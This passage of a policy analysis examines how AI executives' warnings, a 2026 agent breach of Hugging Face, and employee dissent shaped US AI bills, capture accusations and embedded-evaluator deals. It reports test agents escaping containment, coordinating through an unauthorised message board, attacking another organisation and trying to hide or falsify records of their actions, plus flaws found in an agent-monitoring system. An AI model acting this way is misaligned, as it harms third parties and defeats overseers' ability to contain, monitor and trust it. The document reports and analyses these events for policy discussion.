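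An evaluator that depends on Anthropic would most likely be too easy on Anthropic. It could hurt Anthropic's rivals only if it inspected them as well. Hot Air claims that Anthropic and its associates control nearly everyone able to do such inspections, but it relies largely on insinuation about people's private lives. According to Hot Air's own summary, Amodei proposed that evaluators come from the government or from government-licensed organisations, so officials could reject any firm with a conflict of interest.

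### Replies to the charge

Anthropic usually replies that the laws it has supported exempt small developers. This is a good answer to the claim about the laws' effects when the exemption is real, as it was in SB 53. It is a weaker answer to the claim about the company's motives, because a company can want to burden medium-sized rivals, or can accept an exemption because a bill would fail without one.

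A second reply is that most large companies behave as though safety rules would hurt them. Obsolete points out that Google, OpenAI and Meta all fought SB 1047, which would be odd if strict rules favored big developers. Their opposition is strong evidence against an industry-wide plot. It is weaker evidence against the charge that Anthropic in particular expects to gain, because compulsory testing would cost a company that already does a lot of testing less than it would cost its competitors.

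Anthropic has also turned down federal preemption and a legal shield, both of which a company seeking regulatory capture should want. Preemption would replace many state laws with a single one that is easier to influence. Anthropic would accept it only if it were narrow and came after Congress had passed a rigorous law. Sacks accused the companies of wanting an approval process that would supersede product liability, but Anthropic had already proposed in June that obeying the federal rules should give a company no immunity or presumption in its favour under state law. Amodei repeated this in his November essay, in a passage that Zvi quotes and agrees with. OpenAI's requests in 2025 for relief from state laws fit the capture theory better, although Sacks has aimed most of his criticism at Anthropic.

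The warnings themselves may also be bad for business. Fortune quotes another of Amodei's critics, who complained that his talk had soured the public on AI, fed opposition to data centres and made life difficult for AI companies. That complaint is hard to reconcile with the charge that the warnings are a clever way to make money, though both could be true if Anthropic gained while the rest of the industry suffered.

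A warning doesn't become false because the speaker profits from it. In the earlier example with invented numbers, even a warning from a leader who stood to gain by it slightly raised the hearer's belief in the danger. Someone who distrusts Amodei has good reason to ignore his warning and look at other evidence, such as the views of scientists with no product to sell, but not to conclude that AI is safe. Distrust is a better reason to be careful about the law he proposes, since he may have a stake in the details. The same caution applies to his critics, some of whom invest in companies that the rules might burden.

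### Capture that leads to weak rules

People who study AI policy often worry about the opposite kind of capture. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* The experts mainly worried that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others.

| Channel of influence | Interviews in which experts raised it, out of 17 |
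|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing what information officials receive | 9 |
| Officials' deference to high-status companies and people | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Warnings of catastrophe could work through several of these channels. A chief executive who gets senators to discuss biological weapons has helped set their agenda, and one they admire may benefit from his status. But playing down the danger can work the same way. By this standard, OpenAI's campaign against SB 1047 looks at least as much like attempted capture as Anthropic's support for SB 53.

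The study records what experts believed about influence and doesn't measure the influence itself. With 17 interviews, the difference between seven mentions and nine means little. The study is still a useful check on Sacks's definition, which counts a company's support for strict rules as capture but not its success in avoiding them.

### Whether the charge changed officials' minds

By Sacks's reasoning, the more urgently an AI company warns, the more suspicious people should be of the law it wants. An official who came to oppose a law for that reason would illustrate the discrediting effect. Vice President Vance recommended something close to this at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, when he said that if a huge incumbent asks for safety regulation, officials should ask whether it would benefit the public or the incumbent.

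To show that such suspicion changed anyone's mind, we would want an official who was open to a rule and turned against it after learning who supported it. Sacks isn't an example, because by his own account he had already rejected the warnings when he looked for a motive. On a podcast in May 2025, five months before he accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, he called loss of control and mass unemployment legitimate worries that people had hyped to a level for which there was "simply no evidence". He then asked why anyone would exaggerate so much, and suggested they had an agenda. He also preferred to leave AI companies to product liability and market pressure, so he would have opposed an approval agency whoever proposed it.

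Vance's remark is harder to classify because it was a general rule for judging requests from big companies, and he gave it in a speech that also opposed heavy regulation on other grounds. Trump asked his question about industries that seek regulation within days of calling fear of AI a hoax. Each man raised the charge of capture while also expressing another view that was enough by itself to explain his opposition.

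Suspicion may have had more influence on which rules officials would accept. On 14 September 2026, the day he told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", Sacks also said that some transparency and auditing standards would be a good idea, provided the auditors were truly independent of the AI companies. 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026) relays the interview from Bloomberg. He accepted part of what Amodei wanted, with a condition that came from his distrust. Similarly, when he complained about the 10^25 threshold, he allowed that parts of the bill might be reasonable for a narrower group of companies.

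Distrust of the companies has also led people to demand more regulation. Ramos suspects that Amodei's proposals may be an attempt to head off government rules, and concludes that governments should build their own means of oversight. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, responded to Amodei's November essay by saying that "laws are better" than blog posts, and promoted a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's*). The OhmyNews article that repeats Sacks's charge ends by agreeing that people need to discuss AI safety, but says company heads should not lead the discussion.

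Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the essay had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. We can't tell from this how many people disliked the proposals because they came from Amodei. Researchers could find out by showing legislators the same bill, with Anthropic's endorsement on only some copies. State votes are only a rough substitute for that experiment, but Anthropic's support did not stop three states from passing bills it backed.

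## Congress after the warnings and incidents of 2026

In 2023 Congress mostly had warnings and forecasts to consider. Between July and November 2026 it also faced a serious AI incident, public dissent from AI company employees, a joint call from the industry's leaders to slow down, and an election. By 2 December it had still passed no binding safety law for frontier developers. Some of these events came too late to have caused certain bills.

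### The Hugging Face breach

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, later reviewed the incident. According to MeriTalk, they found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Some agents also looked for ways to hide or falsify records of their actions.

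People disagreed about what the breach proved. In Brumfiel's *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* (2026), Malo Bourgon said the agents understood that they were solving their test in a way nobody intended but "just did not seem to care". Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risk of extinction from AI. *OpenAI and Anthropic Run a Crisis Psyop* (2026), a conservative opinion article in RedState, quotes Akhil Verghese, the founder of an AI software company, who thought the agents "did exactly what they were told to do" and blamed poor containment. A legislator who accepts Verghese's account could still want regulation, since a company that can't contain obedient agents may need rules as much as one whose agents disobey.

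### Two bills in two days

Two House bills appeared on 23 July, only two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* and Broadband Breakfast describe its main provisions. The bill would:

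- require audits and safety assessments
- create a new under secretary of commerce, who could license independent organisations to assess AI companies
- let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk"
- stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting

The power to suspend development would be a strong outside restriction, but most of the bill came from a June draft by Obernolte and Trahan, not from the breach. That draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state rules for three years.

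In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also published in June, Amodei called for third-party testing and a government power to block releases. The essay could have influenced the July bill, which has a lot in common with it. But the companies may also have influenced the bill through state laws. Anthropic and OpenAI had helped shape the New York and Illinois laws, and federal bills modelled on those laws would meet less resistance from the industry, according to a reporter quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). OpenAI's Chris Lehane called this approach "reverse federalism". If the ideas reached Congress this way, negotiations over state laws did more to shape the bill than any public warning.

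Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order could owe $20 million a day. The bill covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year.

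Lieu and Moran's AI kill switch bill might not have covered the OpenAI breach, though it looks like a direct response to it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill applies to systems that a company offers to others, and to incidents outside structured testing. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test, and they used a model that the company had not released. Someone writing a bill because of this incident would be unlikely to leave it out, so Lieu and Moran had probably drafted most of the text beforehand and found that the news made it timely. The executives are also unlikely to have won Lieu over in 2026, since he had signed the extinction statement three years earlier.

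### Proposals and dissent before the essay

A letter from AI company employees followed on 28 July, too late to have prompted either bill. On 3 September Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public.

On 9 September Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, announced the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology work out how organisations can detect and control AI agents. They cited the Hugging Face breach as an example of the problem. The bill is one of the clearest cases of a legislative response to an incident, because its subject matches what went wrong.

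Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic at about the same time. He had also worked at OpenAI, and he accused the companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI*. Several other current and former employees of the two companies also spoke publicly about existential risk. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that a burst of cooperation between the parties began that week.

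Some members of Congress were already treating AI as an emergency before the chief executives called for a slowdown. On Friday 11 September, the day before Amodei published his essay, a group of House Democrats wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson, asking that the House stay in session until it had advanced "meaningful, bipartisan AI safeguards". The group, led by Sam Liccardo, whose California district includes part of Silicon Valley, wrote that future generations would find inaction "inexplicable, and unforgivable", according to a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva.

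### The call to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about the pace of development. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face breach, which alarmed him. He thought a swarm of agents with the same faults but greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe, and that every frontier developer should act as though the breach had happened to it.

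Amodei had seen little sense in the pause others demanded in 2023, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, researchers had plenty to study in the models. He believed even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it learning to make AI behave as intended.

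Unlike the extinction statement of 2023, his essay included requests. He wanted governments to require every frontier developer to admit embedded evaluators, and to help companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits. Coordination with authoritarian governments would follow, as far as possible. Only part of this required a law. In a passage that The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes, he wrote that laws take time and that companies should meanwhile set standards together voluntarily.

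Altman, Musk and Hassabis all expressed support on the day the essay appeared. Altman wrote that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks, which suggests that he was not simply following Amodei's lead. Musk wrote only "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. The industry's leaders shared a wish for slower progress, but they gave legislators no common proposal for a statute.

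The following table shows which events came early enough to have prompted each proposal.

| Proposal | Date | OpenAI's disclosure, 21 July | Coxon's resignation, September | Amodei's essay, 12 September | Midterm elections, 3 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft) | June | No | No | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act | 23 July | Barely | No | No | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July | Barely | No | No | No |
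| Ban on superintelligence (announced) | 3 September | Yes | No | No | No |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (announced) | 9 September | Yes | Unclear | No | No |
| Liccardo's letter | 11 September | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Letter from ten House members | 15 September | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act | 19 November | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Officials who cited the executives

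On 13 September, the day after the essay, several leading Democrats cited the executives' words as a reason to regulate. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania called them a "bright flashing red light" for the president and Congress. He said private companies should not be the only ones steering AI, especially when their chief executives were asking for restraint and regulation. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, wanted decisive action to "slow down, as the CEOs have recently acknowledged".

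Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona made the argument from self-interest when he told CNN, "Dr. Frankenstein is telling us the monster is escaping." Hale (2026) used the quotation as a headline.

These statements fit the view that warnings spur regulation better than most of what senators said in 2023. Shapiro, Jeffries and Gallego all cited the executives' position as a reason to act, though none of them said that the executives had changed his mind. But all three were Democrats speaking less than two months before an election, and the president's opposition to AI regulation gave them something to campaign against. Lieu openly linked the issue to the election, blaming the Trump administration for letting the industry "run wild" and adding, "November is coming."

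Ro Khanna, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley, responded to the essay by complaining that Amodei had not gone "nearly far enough". He called for liability or criminal penalties when an AI does something illegal, and for a ban on AI that improves itself. By November he was planning a Human Control Over AI Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards were in place, and would let prosecutors charge AI company employees who disabled safety controls.

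Khanna went further than the executives had, as one would expect if such warnings spur regulation. But he also co-sponsored the ban on superintelligence that Sanders and Casar had announced before the essay, so he may already have favoured strict limits.

### Officials who cited incidents and scientists

Ten House members took a different approach in a letter to Johnson and Jeffries on 15 September. Seven were Democrats, including Trahan and Lieu, and three were Republicans: Obernolte, Scott Franklin of Florida and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania. They warned that Congress "may not receive another warning shot". Their main evidence was the Hugging Face breach and the review by METR and Redwood Research. "OpenAI is not alone," they wrote, citing disclosures by Anthropic and Meta that their agents had also left test environments and hacked other organisations.

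The letter relied partly on the companies, because several of the incidents became public only when a developer disclosed them. But an incident report is easier to check than a forecast of extinction, and outsiders had investigated the most serious case. The signatories also used the disclosures to argue that the country could not rely on "self-selected public reporting" or on the companies' risky testing methods.

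Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing AI developers in 2023, made a similar argument. They were pressing for a vote on their bill to create a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. In their letter to congressional leaders, they wrote that the recent hacks had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage AI agents could do to computer infrastructure, and that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." Hawley had opened an investigation into OpenAI the week before.

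The phrase about lingering doubts is the closest the letters of that September come to stating a change of mind, and in it Hawley and Blumenthal credit the incidents. Both had been calling for tests and audits for three years, so the phrase may overstate how much they had doubted, or they may have meant other people's doubts.

Both letters cited a breach that OpenAI had disclosed eight weeks earlier, but they were written within three days of Amodei's essay and about a week after Coxon and his colleagues spoke out. The warnings may therefore have prompted the letters, with the incidents serving as evidence. Solender thought that the "doomsday warnings" had revived interest in existing bills, naming the Kill Switch and FRONTIER Acts. The congressional calendar may also explain the timing, because the House was about to leave for a six-week recess and anyone who wanted a vote before the election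 had to ask for it that week.

Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, could fear AI without trusting the executives. Sanders preferred to cite scientists. At the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, also on 15 September, he said that AI could escape human control if it surpassed human intelligence, "as many scientists believe could happen". Bannon spoke at the same event about AI going rogue and about the arrogance of the people building it.

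Officials' statements show little sign of Coxon's influence. The *Straits Times* linked lawmakers' calls for new rules to the Anthropic researchers' warnings, and Liccardo sent his letter soon after Coxon resigned. But that timing would also fit a response to the hacks or to the approaching recess.

In the survey by Jacobson and colleagues, Republicans gave private companies more weight than Democrats did. Yet in September 2026 the officials who relied on the executives' authority were Democrats, while the Republicans who joined bipartisan appeals for new rules emphasised the hacks. Trump's position probably contributed to this, because Republicans who cited Amodei would have been siding with a man the president was attacking, whereas citing the hacks meant only asking for better security.

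### Trump, Johnson and the stalled talks

Trump rejected the executives' call almost immediately. In Ireland on 13 September, he said that "whoever wins AI wins" and that critics were raising "things that won't happen". The next day, he asked on Truth Social when an industry had ever sought ruinous regulation, and called the idea that AI would take over the world and destroy humanity a "HOAX". He also argued that the government already had enough authority over AI companies and that restrictions could help China.

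Shapiro and Trump noticed that the executives were asking for something that seemed to harm them. Shapiro concluded that the danger must be serious, while Trump concluded that the request could not be what it seemed. But an industry can ask for costly rules when it fears something worse, such as a disaster that leads to harsher rules, so Trump's question doesn't settle whether the request was what it seemed.

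Conservatives were divided too, and suspicion of the companies evidently did not lead all of them to dismiss the warnings. RedState called the warnings a "psyop" by companies that wanted to shut out competitors, but the writer admitted to having "always been suspicious" of such predictions, so the warnings had not turned a supporter of regulation into an opponent. PJ Media's *AI Companies Are Building Models They Barely Understand and Can't Control* (2026) conceded that "too many of us" saw the danger as exaggerated or a marketing ploy, but argued that when so many developers and safety experts call the newer models an existential threat, "we have no choice but to listen". CBN News' *AI Tells Future Self to Break Free from Humans* (2026) reported that by 18 September Vice President Vance was also warning of "Frankenstein".

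On 13 September Johnson rejected an emergency session to regulate AI, telling CNN that it would mean losing the race to China and that "we don't need everybody to panic right now". He wanted political and industry leaders to "go in a big room, close the door and sort this out", and called on the companies to police themselves.

No federal leader came closer than Johnson to behaving as the reassurance reading predicts. He heard the makers of AI say that it might escape their control, and he turned to them for the solution. But he justified this by citing the race with China and the value of innovation, and he did not claim that the companies had the danger under control. He also largely deferred to the White House, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Nothing suggests that he had planned a binding law and dropped it because of the warnings. Gallego, who thought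 that Congress was moving far too slowly, called for a similar meeting.

An industry source told CNBC that weekend that legislation with "real momentum" was likely to emerge within a week, but none did. By 16 September the window for action before the election was "essentially shut", according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was elusive while Trump remained opposed to regulation.

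The Senate's best chance of passing an AI safety law was a bill that John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had first introduced in November 2023. They were revising it with Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee. Drafts reportedly made companies legally responsible for reducing the harm their models might do. On 29 September Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that the talks had stalled. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," Cruz said. His committee therefore could not consider it before the "lame duck" session, the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress. He said that this frustrated him, though he also blocked a separate bill for an AI Safety Board. Also on 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on safety.

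Some senators blamed Congress itself. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, asked, "Have we gotten election security done?" and "Did we balance a budget?" Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said that Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment". The House went home even though many of his colleagues thought they were living through such a moment.

Congress's inaction in September is weak evidence that the warnings failed to persuade members, because a majority could have believed Amodei completely without enacting a law. Most Senate legislation needs 60 of 100 votes, the Speaker controls what the House votes on, and the president can veto a bill that passes both chambers.

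### The midterm elections

On 3 November the Democrats won both houses. They will hold at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The law firm Crowell & Moring puts the share who called the two together a "crucial or major factor" at 56 percent.

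The poll asked about AI and data centres together, so it doesn't show that half of voters were worried about extinction. People often oppose data centres for local reasons, such as higher electricity bills and water use, and the poll didn't separate these voters from those afraid of superintelligence. In March, long before Coxon resigned, a Gallup survey found that seven in ten Americans opposed building data centres in their area, and in November voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict them.

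The election also sent advocates of AI regulation to Congress. Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat and wants federal safety standards with independent verification. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, proposes to ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement.

Members of both parties also launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and by Moran, the Republican sponsor of the Kill Switch Act. More than two dozen House members joined. They plan to help write AI bills and to quickly find out what happened when an AI system malfunctions. The second task reflects the summer's incidents more than the executives' forecasts.

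Democrats have not settled how Congress should organise its work on AI. Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, declined to rule out a special committee. Some incoming committee leaders have been lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions.

### Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act

On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a tougher FRONTIER Act. The original bill would have barred states from adding new duties in the areas it covered. Her revision has "floor" preemption, so it would override weaker state laws and let stricter ones stand. It would also:

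- expand independent checks on developers
- let federal officials order a company to correct inadequate safeguards
- set up an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department
- require companies to report more kinds of safety incident
- add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement

Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise. She had not yet released the full text. The bill had 11 co-sponsors in mid-November, up from five when Obernolte introduced it in the summer, but still few in a House of 435 members.

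The election explains the change on preemption better than the warnings do. In July Trahan needed a Republican partner and had to offer the industry something in return for new duties. Once her party had won the House, she could drop that concession. The election also strengthened colleagues who wanted federal standards to be a floor that states could exceed. On 9 November Lieu said he would reject a bill that treated them as a ceiling, and on 18 November the House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post.

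### Where Congress stood in early December

On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined five elements of a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and slower development overall. One possible speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The law would also let the government block models it judged unsafe.

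Parts of the essay could reassure as well as alarm. Amodei wrote that the risks of AI can never fall to zero but that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". Zvi remarks that Amodei has to take this position because it is the only way to justify Anthropic's strategy of building the technology to make it safer. A legislator might conclude that careful companies can manage the danger, though Amodei was asking for a law to make every company careful. Casar was not satisfied and answered the essay by calling again for a ban.

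Two days later, Sanders said on the Senate floor that AI was a "national emergency" that demanded immediate action from Congress. He relied on AI experts' warnings that the human race could be in danger without safeguards, as Novak reported in *Bernie Sanders Has Had Enough of This Damn AI Apocalypse* (2026). Even so, federal legislation had "largely stalled," as Stanton wrote in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026). In late November, the Kill Switch Act was still in the Homeland Security Committee, although Lieu hoped to pass it before the new Congress began.

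Congress was advancing other measures connected with AI. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on permits and energy costs that would protect electricity customers from some of the expense of data centres. Johnson and Jeffries both supported adding limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill, after a controversy over Nvidia's dealings with China. Neither measure would restrict how an American company trains or releases a model. Members of both parties could agree on electricity costs and China without being persuaded by AI executives.

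### Separating warnings, incidents, dissent and elections

The seven weeks between OpenAI's disclosure and Coxon's resignation best show what effect the incidents had without the September warnings. In that time members introduced two bills they had probably been preparing already, and Sanders and Casar announced their ban. Gottheimer and Lawler then proposed a bill that addressed rogue agents directly. The incidents were thus enough to produce bills without the September warnings, but earlier warnings may also have contributed, since Amodei had published a long one in June and employees had written their letter in July.

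After that the causes overlap too closely to separate by date. Coxon resigned, Liccardo wrote to Johnson, and Amodei published his essay within about a week. The events also influenced one another. Amodei gave the Hugging Face breach as one of his two reasons for writing, so when Jeffries cited the chief executives he was also indirectly citing the breach. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto expected Amodei's worries to be well received because Coxon and the hacks had prepared the public for them. The essay might have achieved much less in a quiet month.

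The contents of the bills also help distinguish the effect of the warnings from that of the breach. The Hugging Face breach was a failure of containment and security, and it did not involve recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successor. People who knew only of the breach would have proposed rules on testing, cybersecurity and incident reporting, which is mostly what the Stop Rogue AI Act and the ten members' letter contain. Anthropic warned about recursive self-improvement in June, as did Coxon and Amodei in September. By late November, Khanna's planned bill, El-Sayed's framework and Trahan's revision all targeted it, and Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, wanted companies to report unsafe instances of it.

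This is the best evidence that the warnings of 2026 affected the content of federal proposals. It doesn't show that the chief executives deserve the credit, because Coxon raised the same fear a few days before Amodei did, and independent researchers had written about it for decades. The proposals are a planned bill, two frameworks and an outline, none of which is binding.

Republican votes in the new Congress, which meets on 3 January 2027, would be more revealing. Even with every Democrat in support, a bill like Trahan's would need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so it would also need Republican votes, about 31 in the House and 11 in the Senate. Any Republicans who voted to override would defy a president of their own party who had called the danger a hoax, and their reasons would be stronger evidence than anything said in the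 week after Amodei's essay.

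## Warnings accompanied by voluntary restraint

While Congress argued, some of the companies that had asked for rules began to restrain themselves a little. OpenAI and Anthropic gave outside evaluators access and signed a safety accord at the White House, and Anthropic delayed training a model. Officials could take these steps as evidence that regulation was needed or that it wasn't.

Restraint can make a warning easier to believe. Holding back a model costs money and lets competitors catch up, so a leader who privately thought the danger was small would be less willing to do so. An official who reasons this way can count the restraint as further evidence of danger, and so has more reason to want a law.

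But precautions can also make a law look unnecessary. If companies already test their models, let inspectors in and slow down when worried, an official may decide that legislation would only add paperwork. The reassurance reading is more plausible here than in 2023, because the official can point to what the companies do as well as what they know.

Comparing a company's conduct with its requests helps show what it wants. A company hoping to head off a law would call its own precautions sufficient, or ask Congress to require no more than it already does. If it instead asks for binding rules stricter than its own practice, it is inviting burdens it has so far avoided. The comparison has limits, because a company risks little by asking for rules nobody expects Congress to pass, and officials may feel reassured whatever the company intended.

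### Pausing, with conditions

Anthropic's most demanding promise was to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It made this promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes the precautions it will take as its models improve, but dropped it from the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

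The change makes sense if a careful company that stops alone just lets a careless one take the lead. It also shows how weak a voluntary commitment can be, because Anthropic withdrew the pledge for the situation where it mattered most, when keeping it would mean falling behind.

In June Anthropic said it would support a pause if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped on the same terms, according to Fortune (2026). It suggested nuclear missile treaties as a loose model and said that companies would need a credible way to show they had slowed down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think the call was genuine and that Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead".

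Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, proposed a form of restraint that would not require a treaty (quoted in Willison, 2026). The company with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier research, while letting everyone else do so. Howard complained that Anthropic was doing the opposite. He claimed that his rule would stop the frontier from advancing, but a competitor could use the model to overtake its maker. Howard himself opposes slowing AI down, and offered the idea as a test of people who say they want to. It is a good test because the company asking for restraint would give up the most.

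### Evaluators inside the companies

In his September essay, Amodei promised that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators (outside assessors with employee-like access) regardless of what its competitors did. Altman pledged the same for OpenAI.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic also described three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute in public. METR, at the highest level, has similar publication rights and much wider access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started at the lowest level by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's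 August risk report.

OpenAI signed agreements with four groups on 16 November. Apollo Research is examining whether models try to subvert the controls on them. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. Transluce is checking the quality of OpenAI's own safety tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

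| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six, for four months |
| Access | Office space, company hardware, and systems roughly like those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Interviews only with staff OpenAI selects; OpenAI may withhold data for security, intellectual property or technical reasons |
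| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can't suppress a finding for being unfavourable but can limit the supporting evidence |

Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports the limits on Apollo. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Zvi welcomes the agreements but says they fall well short of Altman's pledge. They are short pilots, the evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, and no evaluator is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired agreed that the company was retreating from what Altman had promised. Their dispute with the company may bias them, but the published terms support their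 view.

OpenAI presented the agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House accord, which asks for less than Altman had promised. That same week, California's attorney general sued the company, citing 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Because the agreements followed a lawsuit, they are weaker evidence of OpenAI's beliefs than if the company had made them unprompted.

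Anthropic has kept its promise more fully, although Zvi thinks neither company has delivered full employee-like access. He thinks this is partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. This makes evaluation difficult, since judging a model's risk often requires details of how the company trained it. Both companies also choose their own evaluators, who may hesitate to offend a company that can decline to invite them back.

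### What the evaluators have published

The two most informative public reviews came from work that began before the September promises. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers worked under escort on OpenAI's devices and found weaknesses in its system for monitoring AI agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact and the evaluators were not free to disclose any redactions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

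METR's report on Anthropic, published on 5 November, is awkward for a company calling for a slowdown. After 11 weeks with internal data and interviews with staff, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to three times. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, the rate rose 1.9-fold. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and estimated that about 80 percent of the acceleration came from using AI in research. METR warned that this percentage was very uncertain and that the index may exaggerate progress because it measures tasks that are easy to check.

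Readers can't examine most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions, because Anthropic removed it. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted that "we redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would show other developers how to go faster. This is plausible, but a company protecting commercial secrets would say the same, and he acknowledged that motive too.

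METR's report is better evidence that METR could reach an inconvenient conclusion than that Anthropic sacrificed anything by letting it publish. The main finding contradicted the impression that Anthropic was slowing down. But the report came out two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, and investors may like to hear that a company's models are improving twice as fast as before.

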